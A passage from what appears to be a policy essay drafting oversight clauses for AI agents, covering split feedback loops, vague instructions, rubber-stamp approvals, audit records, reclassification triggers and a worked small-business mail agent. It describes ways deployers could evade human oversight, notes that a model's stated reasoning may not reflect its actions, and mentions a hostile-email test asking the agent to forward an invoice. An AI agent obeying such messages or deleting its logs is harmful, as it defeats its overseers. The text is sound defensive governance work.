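A company could also split one loop between two services. Suppose one service emails offers to customers, and another reads the replies and writes the next day's instructions for the first. Each looks open loop on its own because neither one both emails customers and reads their replies.

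> Services count as one system if one's output can change what another does, directly or through people, and a deployer has connected them or knows they are connected. Whoever connects them is responsible for the whole system.

The limit to known connections matters, because otherwise every trading program in a market would be part of one enormous system. Responsibility is harder to assign when no company runs all the parts. Reid and colleagues distinguish agents under a single organization, which can control the whole system, from agents on a shared platform, where each organization loses that reach, and agents on the open internet, where no central authority governs them. For the last two, the clause needs another sentence:

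> If no deployer can stop the whole loop, each must be able to cut its own connection to it.

The third method is to write an instruction so broad that every goal traces back to it. An owner who tells a mail agent to "handle my correspondence as you think best" can claim to have set the goal behind every message the agent sends.

> An instruction counts as the source of the goal behind an action only if it also forbids some actions of that kind and a reader can tell which ones.

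To check whether the deployer's instruction set the goal behind an agent's emails, an assessor can write down twenty emails the agent might plausibly send and ask two people which ones the instruction forbids. If they find none, or disagree about most of the emails, the model counts as the source of the goal. The phrase "of that kind" in the rule prevents a deployer from forbidding one type of payment and then claiming to have set the goal behind every email.

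### Approving 8,000 actions a day

The clause permits irreversible actions if a person approves each one, so a deployer could also comply by having someone click "approve" without reading. The deployer could even claim that this person, not the model, judges each condition and sets each goal. If the system's feedback loop were open, the clause would then not apply to it at all.

Suppose a company's agent makes 200 runs a day and takes 40 actions in each, and a person has to approve every action. At 10 seconds each, the 8,000 approvals would take a little over 22 hours. One person working an eight-hour shift without a break would have 3.6 seconds for each approval, which is too little time to review an action properly.

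The remedy is to require fewer approvals. If only two of the 40 actions in each run need one, the total falls to 400, and one person can spend a full minute on each and finish in 6 hours and 40 minutes. IMDA describes how GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, reduced its approvers' workload by letting coding agents run some commands in a sandbox without approval.

An approver needs to understand the request as well as have time to consider it. CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, explains complicated commands in plain language. In IMDA's example, it tells the user that a database command will make a compressed backup and leave the original unchanged. But approval can be permanent for that command or project, so one click may authorize many later actions that nobody reviews. To partly guard against this, CodeBuddy asks again when a later command looks suspicious.

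> An approval counts only if the approver could see what the action would do, had the knowledge and time to judge it, and was free to refuse. It covers only the action the approver was shown.

IMDA suggests tracking how often approvers refuse or change a request and how long they take. Very quick answers are a bad sign. A low refusal rate is harder to interpret, since it could mean the approver is careless or the agent rarely makes mistakes. An assessor can tell these apart by planting requests that the approver ought to refuse. An approver who notices only half of such requests has about a one in a thousand chance of catching ten out of ten.

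The AI Act's article on human oversight has similar aims for high-risk systems. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that overseers should be able to interpret the system's outputs, override its decisions and interrupt it, and should stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much.

### Records and reclassification

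An assessor can apply the clause only if the deployer keeps the right records. Four are essential.

| Record | What it must contain |
|---|---|
| What started the run | The person, schedule or event, traced back through any chain of agents |
| What judged the condition | The fixed rule or the version of the model, with the input it received |
| Source of the instruction | The text, its author, its expiry date and every later edit, including edits by the system |
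| Power to stop | Who holds it, how to reach them, and the date and result of the last test |

The record of what decided whether the condition was met shouldn't rely on the model's own explanation, because IMDA warns that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions. An edit history would have shown who wrote MJ Rathbun's instructions.

The agent must not be able to delete these logs. According to Turner, the NCSC also recommends keeping network and access logs from the agent's environment and giving each agent its own identity so that investigators can tell which one acted.

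Instructions are easiest to audit when software can enforce them. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in IMDA's case studies, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the head of human resources issues a digital credential that specifies which employees' records the agent may use and the most it may transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and logs the ones it blocks. This works better for payroll, which has firm limits, than for correspondence.

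*The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) recommends keeping such decisions in a single table with a row for each workflow. Each row sets a separate autonomy level for each kind of action. For example, an agent that removes fraudulent emails can safely read every mailbox, but one wrong deletion can destroy a legitimate message. The row also names the person accountable, the point where someone can intervene, the remaining risk, the events that reopen the decision and an expiry date.

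Under the model clause, the deployer should classify the system again after any of these changes:

- a new tool, permission or connection to another service
- a new trigger, or a wider filter on an existing one
- a new version of the model, or a new or longer memory
- an edit that lets the system do more, whoever made it
- a new use or a new group of people affected
- the departure of an approver or of the person who can stop the system
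- an incident or an unexplained change in behaviour

IMDA would allow a lighter review for minor changes such as refinements to a prompt. That is sensible for style corrections, but the reviewer should ask whether the edit, however short, permits anything new.

Gradual change is harder to catch because no single event marks it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* describes how hard it is to distinguish adaptation that a provider anticipated from a "substantial modification" under the AI Act. It concludes that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in untraceable ways cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. A deployer can at least repeat the original tests at fixed intervals and compare the results, and the expiry date requires a new review even if nobody has noticed a change.

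### The mail agent from start to finish

Suppose the owner of a small business gives the mail agent the standing instruction "Answer routine mail". The agent runs every fifteen minutes, sends about 60 replies a day, can write to any address and never asks for approval.

It can take a listed action, because it sends text that no person has read. The assessor then checks the three conditions.

| Condition | Evidence | Met? |
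|---|---|---|
| Loop | People answer its replies, and it reads their answers in later runs | Yes |
| Trigger | Anyone may write, and the model judges whether to reply | Yes |
| Goal origin | Two readers can't agree on which replies "routine" forbids | Yes |

Any one of these conditions would bring the agent under the clause. The owner can change the third by rewriting the instruction: "Answer questions from suppliers and colleagues about delivery dates and opening hours. Do not discuss prices or agree to anything." Readers can tell which replies the new instruction forbids, so the owner becomes the source of the goal. The other two conditions still apply.

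The permissions need more work. Leaks are possible because the agent reads private mail, takes in text from strangers and can send messages anywhere. The owner sets the mail server to block attachments and reject any recipient not on a list of suppliers and colleagues. Mail from anyone else waits until a person handles it.

Nobody can recall a sent email, so the duty on undoing requires limits or approval. The owner caps the agent at 80 replies a day and holds each reply in the outbox for fifteen minutes so that somebody can cancel it. That delay is useless at night, so replies written after six o'clock wait until morning. A fixed filter also holds any draft containing a currency sign until the owner approves it. If the filter catches six drafts a day and each takes two minutes to check, the owner spends 12 minutes a day on approvals. Checking all 60 replies with the same care would take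 two hours, and the owner might as well write many of them. The filter will miss a promise that mentions no money, which is one reason to keep the daily cap.

The owner names the office manager as the person to take over from the agent. The manager checks the sent folder at noon and at five. If the manager hasn't confirmed the second check by six, the agent saves its replies as drafts and sends nothing until someone confirms the check.

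To test the power to stop the agent, the owner revokes a test copy's permission to answer one supplier and checks that the copy ignores that supplier's next message. The office manager can also cancel the agent's mail password, which works even if the harness has stopped responding.

The two remaining tests cover the loop and trigger conditions. In the loop test, simulated suppliers correspond with the agent over several hundred runs, so that the agent's replies affect what it reads next. In the trigger test, the assessor sends the agent hostile messages, including one that asks it to forward an invoice to a new address. For the first month after release, the agent works only from nine to five, following the NCSC's advice to begin in office hours.

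The assessor checks that the four records exist and approves the agent for twelve months. In March the owner adds job applicants to the list of recipients and tells the agent to reject anyone without a driving licence. The agent's model, clock and control profile stay the same, but its use has changed, so the approval lapses until somebody assesses the agent again. In the EU, screening applicants would also make it a high-risk system.
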